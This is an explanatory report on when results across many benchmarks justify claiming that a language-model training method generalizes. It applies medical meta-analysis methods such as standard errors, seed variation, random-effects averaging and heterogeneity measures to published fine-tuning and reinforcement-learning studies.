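# When results across many benchmarks justify claims that a training method generalizes

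## What it means to say that a training method generalizes

A training method is a procedure that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training methods include fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model's better attempts), and further training on synthetic documents. Researchers who propose a method usually try it on several benchmarks, each a fixed set of test questions or scenarios with a scoring rule. When most of the scores go up, they often conclude that the method generalizes. Whether the scores support that conclusion is a statistical question. Medical statisticians have long studied the similar question of when the results of several trials justify expecting a treatment to work on the next group of patients.

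Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes an open model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. It tests the fine-tuned model and the original on ten benchmarks: four in mathematics, three in programming, two in school science and one in following instructions. The fine-tuned model scores higher on eight and lower on two. The researchers publish all ten differences and write that their method generalizes. An engineer at a hospital reads the paper and wonders whether to use the method on a model that will summarize patients' notes.

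The effect on one benchmark is the score of the model trained with the method minus the score of a comparable model trained without it, so scores of 66% and 61% give an effect of 5 points. A domain is a group of tasks that share subject matter or setting, such as mathematics or agentic office work (long jobs that a model carries out with software tools). Tasks that resemble the training data, here the four mathematics benchmarks, are in-domain, and the other six benchmarks are out-of-domain. The target domain is the new setting in which someone wants to rely on the method, here the patients' notes, and none of the ten benchmarks comes from it.

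Benchmarks rarely divide that cleanly into in-domain and out-of-domain. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks and tested it on six outside benchmarks. Scores rose on all six, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. All six could be called in-domain because they consist mostly of programming and other command-line work, but the researchers also list how each differs from the training data. SWE-Bench Pro uses the same format as the training tasks. Terminal-Bench 3 has harder tasks and an open internet connection. SWE-Marathon requires building complete systems, which takes hours, in a harness (the software that supplies a model's tools and prompts) that was not used in training. Benchmarks therefore resemble the training data to different degrees and in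 different respects, and one can be close to it in subject but have much longer tasks.

### Four claims

"It generalizes" can mean at least four things.

1. The method helped on these benchmarks.
2. It helps on average over tasks like these.
3. It helps on most new tasks like these.
4. It helps in a named domain unlike these.

Although Claim 1 is only about past results, looking at the scores is not enough to establish it. A benchmark has a limited number of questions and a model's answers vary from run to run, so a score can rise by luck. If each of the ten imagined results were a separate coin toss, a method that did nothing would still produce eight or more rises about one time in eighteen. The baseline score can vary too. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 requests for new features in existing software, the public leaderboard gave Kimi K2.7 Code 31.0% before the extra training, while Mehta and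 colleagues got 26.5% from the same model in the same harness. Their trained model scored 43.4%, a gain of 12.4 or 16.9 points depending on the baseline, and they headline the smaller figure. That score is well above both baselines, but a score of 29% would have been an improvement on one and a decline from the other.

Claim 2 also covers tasks that nobody ran. Even if the laboratory had tested on enough questions to rule out chance and make claim 1 certain, the ten benchmarks could still be unusually favorable to the method. Four of the ten are in mathematics, where the training should help most, and a different mix would give a different average. Anyone who asserts claim 2 has to say which tasks count as "like these", and a short list of benchmarks gives them little basis for deciding. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues checked 103 papers from four large machine-learning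 conferences and found an average of 4.1 datasets per paper. More than 65% of the papers used three or fewer.

A method can also have a positive average effect while making most tasks worse. Suppose a method adds 10 points on one task in three and takes 2 points off each of the others. Its average effect is +2 points, so claim 2 is true, but it makes two tasks in three worse, so claim 3 is false. Whether claim 3 holds depends on the spread of the effects as well as their average. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, compare eight real trials of human albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, with 80 invented studies. The treatment's effect shows no detectable variation across the eight trials, while the effects in the invented studies vary widely in both size and direction. Yet the usual calculation gives both collections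 the same average effect and the same standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that average. A doctor couldn't tell from those two numbers whether a treatment's effect is consistent. Statisticians express the spread as a prediction interval, a range for the true effect on one new task of the same kind.

There is some direct evidence that success on visible tasks can be a poor guide to success on hidden ones. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025) compares how the entries in a fine-tuning contest scored on open and hidden tasks. The two sets of scores were barely correlated (−0.08 in one track and 0.18 in the other). Either the entrants had overfitted to the open tasks, or the two sets of tasks tested different skills. Fine-tuning may well have helped every entry on the hidden tasks, but one entry's advantage over another on the open tasks did not carry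 over.

Claim 4 is about a kind of task the laboratory did not test. The laboratory's benchmarks measure the method's effects only on mathematics and programming, however many there are and however well their results agree. To conclude that the method also works on patients' notes, the engineer needs either a test on notes or a good explanation of why the method works that also covers notes.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Gemma, by reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved consistently at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On the BoxNet task, for instance, Qwen's success rate on single attempts rose from 3.8% to 9.9% while Gemma's fell. Cheng and colleagues' explanation, which they prove for a simplified model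 of reasoning, is that reinforcement learning shifts a model towards the strategies that succeed on training problems resembling the new one. If none of those strategies works on the new task, the model gets worse at it, however much its mathematics has improved. On this account, whether the method transfers depends on the training data, the new task and the strategies the original model tended to use, so mathematics scores alone cannot show whether it will.

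Distant transfer can still happen, but researchers have to test for it to know that it did. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work from their own group in which training on office tasks, none of them software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

Each of the four claims goes further beyond the scores than the one before, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones, so each needs its own evidence. A method that adds 1 point on nine tasks and loses 20 on the tenth helps on most tasks but lowers the average score, so claim 3 can hold where claim 2 fails. A method could also greatly improve performance on patients' notes without improving it on programming.

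### Benchmarks as studies

Meta-analysis is the statistical combination of results from separate studies of the same question. Karl Pearson pooled studies of typhoid inoculation in 1904, and Gene Glass coined the term in 1976. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, describes two stages. First, the reviewer expresses every study's result in the same way, for example as the difference between treated and untreated patients. The reviewer then takes a weighted average by multiplying each study's estimate by a weight, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the weights. More precise studies ordinarily get more weight. The reviewer also has to decide whether all the studies estimate the same effect or whether the true effect differs between studies, in which case the average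 describes only the middle of a range.

In a meta-analysis of machine learning results, each benchmark corresponds to a study and the training method to a treatment. The model trained with the method corresponds to the treated patients, and the comparison model to the untreated ones. *Ranger* (Sertkan, Althammer and Hofstätter, 2023) presents software built on this mapping, following a 2018 proposal by Soboroff for evaluating search engines. One demonstration compares BERT, a language model, with a smaller version called DistilBERT on seven language tasks. DistilBERT does about 2% worse overall. It does 8% worse on one task and 11% better on another, but those two estimates are so imprecise that each gets less than 2% of the total weight. A plain average of the seven differences would have given these two results, the noisiest of the seven, the same weight as the others.

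The analogy is imperfect because nobody draws benchmarks at random from all possible tasks, and because the people who develop a method generally decide which benchmarks to run. Medicine has the first problem too. Higgins and colleagues call it a common misinterpretation to treat studies as a random sample, since researchers design each new study in the light of earlier ones. Benchmark builders do the same. Terminal-Bench 4, for example, is Terminal-Bench 3 with 8 tasks removed and 19 more fixed. Higgins and colleagues prefer to base the inference on a judgement that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand suggests on which of them the effect will be larger. This avoids assuming random sampling, but the judgement has to be believable. In the imagined case it isn't, because anyone would have expected a larger effect on the mathematics benchmarks.

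The comparison with medical trials is also strained because one laboratory often runs every benchmark. Ten medical trials usually involve ten groups of patients and several teams of doctors, whereas ten benchmarks in one paper often involve a single pair of models. If that training run happened to go well, all ten scores benefit together, and if the method suits only that base model, we can't tell from any of the ten. A closer medical parallel might be one trial that measures ten outcomes, such as blood pressure, sleep and weight, in the same patients. Such a trial provides good evidence about the breadth of a drug's effects in those patients and much less about its effects in anyone else. The Qwen and Gemma results suggest that whether a training method works on other base models is a real concern.

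### External and construct validity

Liao and colleagues contrast internal and external validity, two older ideas from measurement theory. Internal validity concerns faults within a single benchmark, such as a weak comparison model or test questions that leaked into the training data. External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Claim 1 needs only internal validity, while the other three need external validity as well.

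Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) examine these assumptions in more detail in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, and argue that a conclusion drawn from a benchmark score is no stronger than the evidence for the assumptions behind it. A generalization inference, in their terms, goes from a model's score on the test questions to its expected score on an unlimited supply of questions from the same source. It holds if the questions are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one source and are numerous enough. This is the usual sense of "generalization" in machine-learning theory, but it is far narrower than what researchers mean when they announce that a method generalizes, and it takes the laboratory only as far as claim 1. An extrapolation inference extends the conclusion to other benchmarks, as claims 2 and 3 require, and needs evidence that performance stays stable when the questions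 and their source change. A conceptualization inference goes from benchmarks to a task described in ordinary words, such as "summarizing patients' notes", and needs an argument that is partly about meaning, to show that the tests capture what the job involves. Claim 4 usually needs both extrapolation and conceptualization.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to measure progress in computer vision. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original recipe, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that rankings carry over to other image benchmarks much better than absolute scores do. This helps researchers who study effects, because an effect is a difference between two models and can persist on a new test even when both scores fall. But ImageNet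 and its replacements all consist of everyday pictures, and rankings may not carry over to other kinds of images. Liao and colleagues report that among models first trained on ImageNet, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better at reading chest X-rays.

A test has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named for. Liao and colleagues describe a textbook failure, also from chest X-rays. Some classifiers seemed good at spotting collapsed lungs, but researchers noticed that most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and that the classifiers were spotting the drains. When the researchers filtered out those images, performance fell by more than 20% on the cases that mattered to doctors. Fine-tuning can mislead in the same way. A model might gain five points on a mathematics benchmark because it has learnt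 to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it. The gain would be real and would repeat on every benchmark with the same scoring program, but the model would be no better at mathematics.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks it reviewed came with a justification of why they are a valid measure of something important. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) borrows a check from psychology, which is to compare two independently built benchmarks for the same ability. If both measure that ability, their scores should correlate strongly. A weak correlation means that at least one of them measures something else, but a strong correlation doesn't prove that both are valid, since they may reward the same shortcut.

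## Measuring the effect on each benchmark and averaging the results

Averaging results across benchmarks requires the effect on each benchmark and the standard error of that effect. Papers nearly always publish enough to calculate the effect, but they often omit the standard error, and the error bars they do publish can be wrong. Miller (2024) argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the error bars in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models were probably too narrow on some benchmarks and too wide on others.

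### The standard error of one effect

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, each marked right or wrong. The original model gets 290 right (58%) and the trained model gets 310 right (62%), so the effect is 4 percentage points. On 400 of the questions, both models are right or both are wrong. Of the other 100, only the trained model gets 60 right and only the original model gets 40 right, which gives the net gain of 20 questions.

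Call the number of questions n, the number newly solved b and the number newly failed c. Each question then has a difference of +1, −1 or 0. The average difference is (b − c)/n, which is the effect, and the variance of the differences is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Dividing that variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the effect:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √(100 − 0.8)/500, or 2.0 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.1 to 7.9 points, so it just excludes zero.

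A reader who has only the two percentages might treat them as scores on two separate sets of questions. At about 60% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.1. The interval then runs from −2.1 to 10.1, which includes zero, so the same gain looks as though it could be luck. Comparing the scores question by question narrows the interval because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Much of the luck in the choice of questions therefore affects both scores equally and cancels out.

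Readers can't work out b and c from the percentages alone. The same 4-point gain could come from 20 questions newly solved and none newly failed, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points, or from 120 newly solved and 100 newly failed, which gives 3.0 points. For readers without the question-by-question results, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb based on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models: the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of a single score. Here the rule gives 2.2 points, close to the correct 2.0.

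Researchers can also reduce the noise from a model's varying answers by asking each question several times and averaging. Wang calculates the effect for a model that gets half the questions right on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. The smallest detectable difference is about 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. On very small benchmarks, a single run is close to useless. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each without retraining them, and found that scores varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions.

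Averaging repeated answers does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, and a benchmark may contain fewer independent questions than it seems to. MGSM's 2,500 items are 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller accounted for this correlation, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text, the standard error tripled.

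### Variation between training runs

The formula above accounts for how one trained model's results might have varied with different questions. It does not account for differences between training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Training again with the same data and settings but a different seed would produce a somewhat different model. A claim about a training method should hold whatever the seed.

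In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. When accuracy did not improve, they spent several weeks building five more training datasets. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Every difference between datasets and recipes that they had been trying to explain was smaller than that range. The usual error bar for their 1,000 questions, ±3.4 points, did not reveal this variation between seeds.

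A longer benchmark does little to reduce the variation between training runs. Noise in individual answers averages out over many questions, but as Wang points out, a training seed can shift many answers in the same direction. Only more training runs reduce this variation. If s is the standard deviation between runs and the researchers average r runs, the full standard error is √(SE² + s²/r), where SE is the paired standard error. If they also trained the comparison model, the formula needs a similar term for it. For the 4-point gain above, a single run with s = 2 raises the standard error from 2.0 to 2.8. With the Greek value of 4.4, it rises to 4.8, which is larger than the gain.

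The usual size of s is uncertain. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve a small language model, provides one of the wider samples. Most of its standard deviations over three seeds are between 1 and 3 points, but one for programming reaches 6.9. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which measures how far a model's actions depend on its stated reasoning, three runs of one recipe gave estimates of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the direction of the effect depended on the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case.

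Other groups' runs varied much less. Two runs of one recipe in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark but one, where they differed by 4.0. Three near-identical reinforcement learning runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) largely agreed, and most of the variation on its small benchmarks came from the evaluation, not the training. All these estimates are rough. With three runs and normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed value. The Greek runs don't look normally distributed, since two agree closely and one collapsed.

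Where nobody has repeated the training, an s of 1 to 3 points seems a fair working assumption, though it is occasionally much larger. Even 1 to 3 points is enough to obscure many published gains. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 runs of each recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from reinforcement learning, puts the number for a 2-point gain at about 100 and adds that almost nobody runs that many.

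### Points, odds and relative gains

So far the effect has been a difference in percentage points. Two other scales are common. The relative gain divides the difference by the original score. The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a model with 60% accuracy has odds of 1.5. An odds ratio above 1 is an improvement. The same 2 points look very different on these scales:

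| Score before and after | Points | Relative gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | +2 | +100% | 2.04 |
| 60% to 62% | +2 | +3.3% | 1.09 |
| 96% to 98% | +2 | +2.1% | 2.04 |

The three scales always show the same direction of effect on any one benchmark, but they can give different answers about which of two benchmarks improved more, and therefore about how consistent a method is. If a method multiplied the odds by exactly 1.5 on every benchmark, it would add 4 points to a score of 10%, 10 points to a score of 50% and 3 points to a score of 90%. Measured in points, its effect would appear to vary a good deal between benchmarks.

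Deeks and colleagues report that in medicine, relative measures tend to be more consistent across trials than absolute differences. They generally recommend combining ratios and then translating the result back into absolute terms for readers, though they call the odds ratio the hardest of these measures to understand. Whether ratios are also more consistent across benchmarks is an open question, and differences in points are easier to understand, so it is sensible to run the analysis on more than one scale and check whether the conclusion holds. Ratios can be averaged correctly by averaging their logarithms and converting back. A plain average of odds ratios of 2 and 0.5 gives 1.25, although the two effects should cancel out.

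### Two kinds of average

Once each benchmark has an estimated effect and a standard error (SE), the effects need to be weighted and averaged. *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024) describes the two standard models. The common-effect model assumes that the true effect is the same on every benchmark and that the results differ only by chance, so it weights each benchmark by 1/SE². The random-effects model lets the true effects differ, with a standard deviation of τ around their average, and weights each benchmark by 1/(SE² + τ²). In both models, the standard error of the average is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight.

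Suppose a method changes performance by −1 point on a benchmark of 8,000 questions and by +4 and +5 points on two benchmarks of 500. If about a fifth of the answers change on each, the standard errors are 0.5, 2.0 and 2.0 points. The common-effect weights are 4, 0.25 and 0.25, so the large benchmark gets 89% of the total weight and the average is −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.5. The usual estimate of τ from these three results is about 3.5 points. The random-effects weights are then 0.080, 0.062 and 0.062, which lowers the large benchmark's share to 39% and raises the average to +2.3 points, with a standard error of 2.2.

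Both answers are calculated correctly, but they rest on different assumptions. If the method had the same effect on every task, the benchmark with 8,000 questions would provide by far the best evidence and should dominate the average. If the effect depends on the task, those questions measure it very precisely for one task and provide no evidence about the others. The random-effects average treats the three benchmarks as a sample from a wider range of tasks, which is necessary to support a claim that the method helps on average across such tasks. Its standard error is large because three benchmarks provide little evidence about that range. As τ grows, the weights approach equality and the result approaches the plain average over benchmarks.

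Medical researchers routinely confuse an average of differing effects with an estimate of one common effect. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, looked at 44 reviews that used a random-effects model and found none that correctly described the result as an average of differing effects. Of 31 reviews that did not use one, 26 showed signs of moderate or large variation between studies and included no reason for ignoring it. Deeks and colleagues warn that when effects vary, a common-effect average may describe an effect that exists in no population. They also advise against using a significance test for variation to choose between the models, since the test easily misses variation when there are few studies.

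Small benchmarks are noisy, and if results on them also came out suspiciously well, the extra weight they get in a random-effects average will make the problem worse. Wang, who proposes combining benchmarks by their z-scores (each effect divided by its standard error), argues that a plain average of HumanEval and MMLU, a general knowledge test with around 10,000 questions, would probably be worse than MMLU alone. Yet Wang recommends equal weights for the z-scores as a starting point, because different benchmarks may measure different abilities. However, an average z-score measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

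### Eighteen models on sixteen benchmarks

The choice of weights for the average matters a great deal in *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest studies of whether reinforcement learning transfers. Hu and colleagues compared 18 open-weight models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, each with the base model it started from. They used 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five that draw on knowledge of medicine, law, finance and general facts. Because the 18 models differ in data, algorithm and settings, they also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one base model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, separately on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in programming and in knowledge-based reasoning, with everything else unchanged.

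Across the 18 models, the average effect was +2.87 points in-domain and −3.19 points out-of-domain. Hu and colleagues conclude that the gains transfer inconsistently and can vanish on tasks that require a different kind of reasoning.

To check how robust these averages are, this report made the following calculations from the published scores of every model on every benchmark. Treating the 18 models as independent gives the out-of-domain average a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the average is only about one standard error below zero. Five of the models share a base model, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The in-domain average depends heavily on two models from the Absolute Zero family, whose base versions scored close to zero on several programming benchmarks. Without those two models, it falls from +2.87 to −0.2.

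The result also depends on the scale. Out-of-domain, the average change in points is negative, but the average odds ratio of 1.32 and the average relative gain of 90.6% both suggest improvement. One model with an odds ratio of 8.5 raises the average odds ratio above 1. Averaging the logarithms of the odds ratios and converting back gives 0.92, a slight decline, consistent with the change in points. Three models produce the entire relative gain, and the other 15 average −3%. The 672% gain given for one of the three, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, must be an error, because none of that model's five out-of-domain scores rose by more than 6%.

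In the controlled experiment, the model trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in-domain and lost 1.81 points out-of-domain. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of questions, multiplied by the number of times they ran it. These are its effects on the 12 out-of-domain benchmarks, in points:

| Benchmark | Effect | Benchmark | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | +4.0 | Codeforces | +1.0 |
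| HumanEval | +3.7 | USACO | +0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | +2.8 | LegalBench | −0.1 |
| PubMedQA | +2.0 | BigCodeBench | −0.3 |
| Polyglot | +1.3 | MedQA | −2.8 |
| TabFact | +1.0 | FinBench | −7.3 |

Scores rose on eight of the 12 benchmarks. The average change is about +0.5 points if each benchmark counts equally, compared with −1.81 if each question does. Leaving out FinBench, a set of financial problems, raises the equal-weight average to +1.2. With all 12 included, giving the seven programming benchmarks as a group the same weight as the five knowledge benchmarks makes the average +0.2. Weighting by questions gives the expected change on a question drawn at random from all the benchmarks combined, many of which are about finance. Equal weights are better for estimating the change on a typical benchmark in the list, while the FinBench result is more relevant to using the model in a bank.

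An average change of +0.5 points from a single training run doesn't justify replacing "reinforcement learning on mathematics hurts elsewhere" with "it helps elsewhere". A second mathematics run with a different algorithm averages −0.7 points with equal weights, and both figures are within the ordinary spread between runs. There is stronger evidence for the fall on FinBench, since all five models that Hu and colleagues trained from this base on different data or with a different algorithm lost between 4.5 and 10.6 points there. But the fall isn't inevitable, because four of the five models that other groups built on the same base improved on FinBench. The contrast between domains also remains after reweighting, as the in-domain gain is still 2.9 points when the four mathematics benchmarks count equally.

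Hu and colleagues mark the out-of-domain loss as statistically significant. They use the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines the benchmarks into a single odds ratio, here 0.93, and checks whether it differs from 1. Like the common-effect model, the test assumes that the effect, here the odds ratio, is the same on every benchmark. The published scores imply an odds ratio of about 0.75 on FinBench and 1.20 on LiveCodeBench, so 0.93 describes neither well. With thousands of questions, the test can provide strong evidence that the pooled odds ratio is below 1 without showing what would happen on another benchmark. It also ignores the pairing of answers and the variation between training runs.

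Reweighting the benchmarks can reverse even the paper's most dramatic example. Hu and colleagues single out the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, trained for programming, for losing a weighted average of 23.31 points on unseen domains (an appendix table puts the loss at 38.80). Six of its nine out-of-domain benchmarks improved, one by 69 points, and weighting all nine equally gives an average gain of 14 points. The reported loss comes mainly from LegalBench, where the score dropped by 44 points. LegalBench must have at least 43% of the total weight for the weighted average to reach −23.31.

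Weighting benchmarks equally doesn't always turn a negative average positive. ZR1-1.5B, trained on mathematics and programming, improved on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, stayed level on one and declined on three. Two of the declines were about a point each, but its FinBench score fell by 25 points, from 52.0% to 26.6%. With equal weights, its average change over all 16 benchmarks was +0.5 points. On the five out-of-domain benchmarks, four of which improved, the average change was −2.9 points with equal weights and −5.47 with Hu and colleagues' weights. A paper that counted improvements could truthfully report gains on three-quarters of the benchmarks, and readers who wanted the model for financial work wouldn't know that its FinBench score had fallen by about half.

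## How much the effect varies between tasks, and why

Results on individual benchmarks vary more than a method's true effect does, because chance errors would make them differ even if the effect were the same on every task. Between-task heterogeneity, written τ in the random-effects model, is the standard deviation that remains after removing the variation due to chance. Statisticians usually report it with two related quantities, Q and I².

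### Q, I² and τ²

Suppose there are k benchmarks. Let y be the estimated effect on each one, w = 1/SE² its weight, and ȳ the common-effect average. We write Σ for a sum over the benchmarks.

Q = Σ w(y − ȳ)²

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

Q tests whether chance alone could explain the differences between the results. If the true effect were the same on every benchmark, Q would average about k − 1 (its "degrees of freedom"), and a much larger value is evidence that the effect varies. I² is the share of the observed variation that chance does not explain. τ² is the variance of the true effects, so its square root, τ, is in percentage points like the effects. If Q is below k − 1, both I² and τ² are set to zero. This formula for τ² is the oldest and simplest, and Deeks and colleagues report that newer estimators generally perform better.

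Suppose a laboratory tests a method on six benchmarks and measures effects of +8, +6, +1, +7, −3 and +5 points, each with a standard error of 1.5. The average is 4.0. The results differ from the average by 4, 2, −3, 3, −7 and 1 points, and the squares of these differences sum to 88. Dividing by 1.5² gives Q = 39.1 on 5 degrees of freedom. If the true effect were the same on every benchmark, Q would exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time, so the effect almost certainly differs between these benchmarks. I² is (39.1 − 5)/39.1, or 87%. When the standard errors are equal, τ² is the variance of the results minus the squared standard error, here 17.6 − 2.25 = 15.35. The standard deviation of the true effects, τ, is therefore 3.9 points, about as large as the average effect.

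The common-effect model gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 points, which suggests that the method helps. The random-effects model gives the same average, but its interval, with the Hartung-Knapp correction, is −0.4 to 8.4, which includes zero. The second interval is wider mainly because the standard error of the average is larger. The common-effect model counts only the chance error within each benchmark, which gives a standard error of 1.5/√6, or 0.61 points. The random-effects model adds the variation between benchmarks, which gives √(17.6/6), or 1.71. The correction widens the interval further by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.57, because six results provide only a rough estimate of τ. Without the correction, the random-effects interval would be 0.6 to 7.4.

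These results would therefore support the claim that the method helped on the six benchmarks, but not that it helps on average over tasks like them.

With only two benchmarks, the Hartung-Knapp correction uses a multiplier of 12.7, which makes the interval too wide to be useful. The corrected interval can also be too narrow when the estimate of τ is zero. For two or three studies, Deeks and colleagues recommend calculating the interval both with and without the correction.

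### What these numbers can hide

I² depends on how large the true variation is compared with the chance error, so an I² of 87% does not necessarily mean that the effects vary widely. Suppose another method's effects on six benchmarks were +5.3, +4.7, +3.0, +5.0, +1.7 and +4.3 points, with standard errors of 0.5. The average would still be 4.0 and I² would still be 87%, but τ would be only 1.3 points and every effect would be clearly positive. I² also depends on the number of questions, because more questions reduce the chance error. If a fifth of the answers change between the two models and τ is 3.9 points, I² would be about 49% with 125 questions per benchmark and 98% with 8,000. Switching to longer benchmarks would therefore raise I² even if the method's effects were no less consistent.

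A non-significant Q test is just as easy to misread. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. At the usual 5% level, the test would detect the variation only about 27% of the time with four benchmarks and about 72% of the time with 20. Papers in Liao and colleagues' survey used about four datasets on average, so a typical paper could easily fail to detect variation large enough to matter. Deeks and colleagues mention a looser threshold of 10% as one response, but with four benchmarks that would only raise the chance of detection to about 37%.

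τ answers the practical question most directly, but a few benchmarks can't pin it down. For the six benchmarks above, the Q-profile method, which calculates a confidence interval for τ, gives 2.1 to 10.2 points. Any estimate of τ also depends on having the right standard errors. If differences between training runs add 2 points of independent noise to each result, the full standard error is 2.5 instead of 1.5, and τ falls from 3.9 to 3.4. A laboratory that ignored this noise would mistake part of it for a difference between tasks.

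### Looking for a moderator

If the effect varies, the obvious next step is to find out what it varies with. A moderator is a feature of the task, model or training run that helps explain the variation, such as the subject of the questions or the size of the model. Meta-regression estimates how the effect changes with a moderator x:

y = β₀ + β₁x + u + e

β₀ is the average effect when x is zero, and β₁ is the change in the average effect when x rises by one. For a yes-or-no feature, x is 0 or 1, and β₁ is the difference in average effect between the two groups. u is the variation between tasks that the moderator doesn't explain, and e is the chance error. With a good moderator, the standard deviation of u will be much smaller than the original τ.

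Deeks and colleagues repeat the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each moderator, and more if the studies are unevenly divided. Few papers on training methods have enough benchmarks to examine even one moderator.

With fewer benchmarks, it is easy to find a moderator that isn't real. Suppose the two worst of the six imagined benchmarks, with effects of +1 and −3, happen to be the only ones with multiple-choice questions. They average −1 and the other four average +6.5. Splitting the benchmarks this way reduces the unexplained τ from 3.9 points to 1.0 and accounts for 85% of the variation in the results. The researchers might conclude that the method works except on multiple-choice questions. But there are 31 ways to divide six benchmarks into two groups, and someone who has seen the results will naturally notice features that separate the high ones from the low ones. Even if the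 effects were random draws from a normal distribution, splitting a large number of them at the average would account for 64% of their variance, and with only six the best split usually accounts for more.

Leaving out the −3 as an exception would make the method seem to help on average, because the other five benchmarks average +5.4, with a corrected interval of 2.0 to 8.8. Deeks and colleagues warn that researchers can usually find some feature that makes an inconvenient study different from the rest. They recommend naming a few moderators before looking at the results, with a scientific reason for each, and treating any found later as hypotheses.

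The effect on each task is the new score minus the original model's score. If the original score was low by bad luck, the effect will be too high by the same amount, so the two will be correlated even if the method works equally well on every task. Larger effects on tasks where the original model scored poorly therefore don't by themselves show that weak scores leave more room for improvement.

### The chain-of-thought meta-analysis

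One meta-analysis had enough results to narrow a general claim about chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested the belief, which they considered common, that this prompting helps on nearly all reasoning problems. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared it with answering directly, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets in total. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without considering the scores.

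The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the other categories, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found a similar pattern. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output. This comparison within one benchmark is useful because the questions share a format and a scoring rule. However, the equals sign was sometimes only in the output, so the split partly reflects how the model answered.

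They also had evidence about the cause from mathematics and logic problems, where they separated making a formal plan from carrying it out. Having a plan and then answering directly did not produce most of the gain. Models did much better when they worked through the steps, and usually better still when a conventional solver carried out the plan instead. This is a reason to expect the same pattern on new tasks that involve a lot of calculation.

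The pattern has exceptions. In the study's own tests on knowledge, commonsense and less formal kinds of reasoning, 59 of 182 comparisons still showed a significant benefit, although 26 of those were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro. The study did not estimate τ, so it doesn't measure how much the effect varies within a category.

The study is about prompting, which leaves a model's weights unchanged, and its survey excluded models fine-tuned to use chain-of-thought. It therefore does not show that training a model to reason helps only with mathematics.

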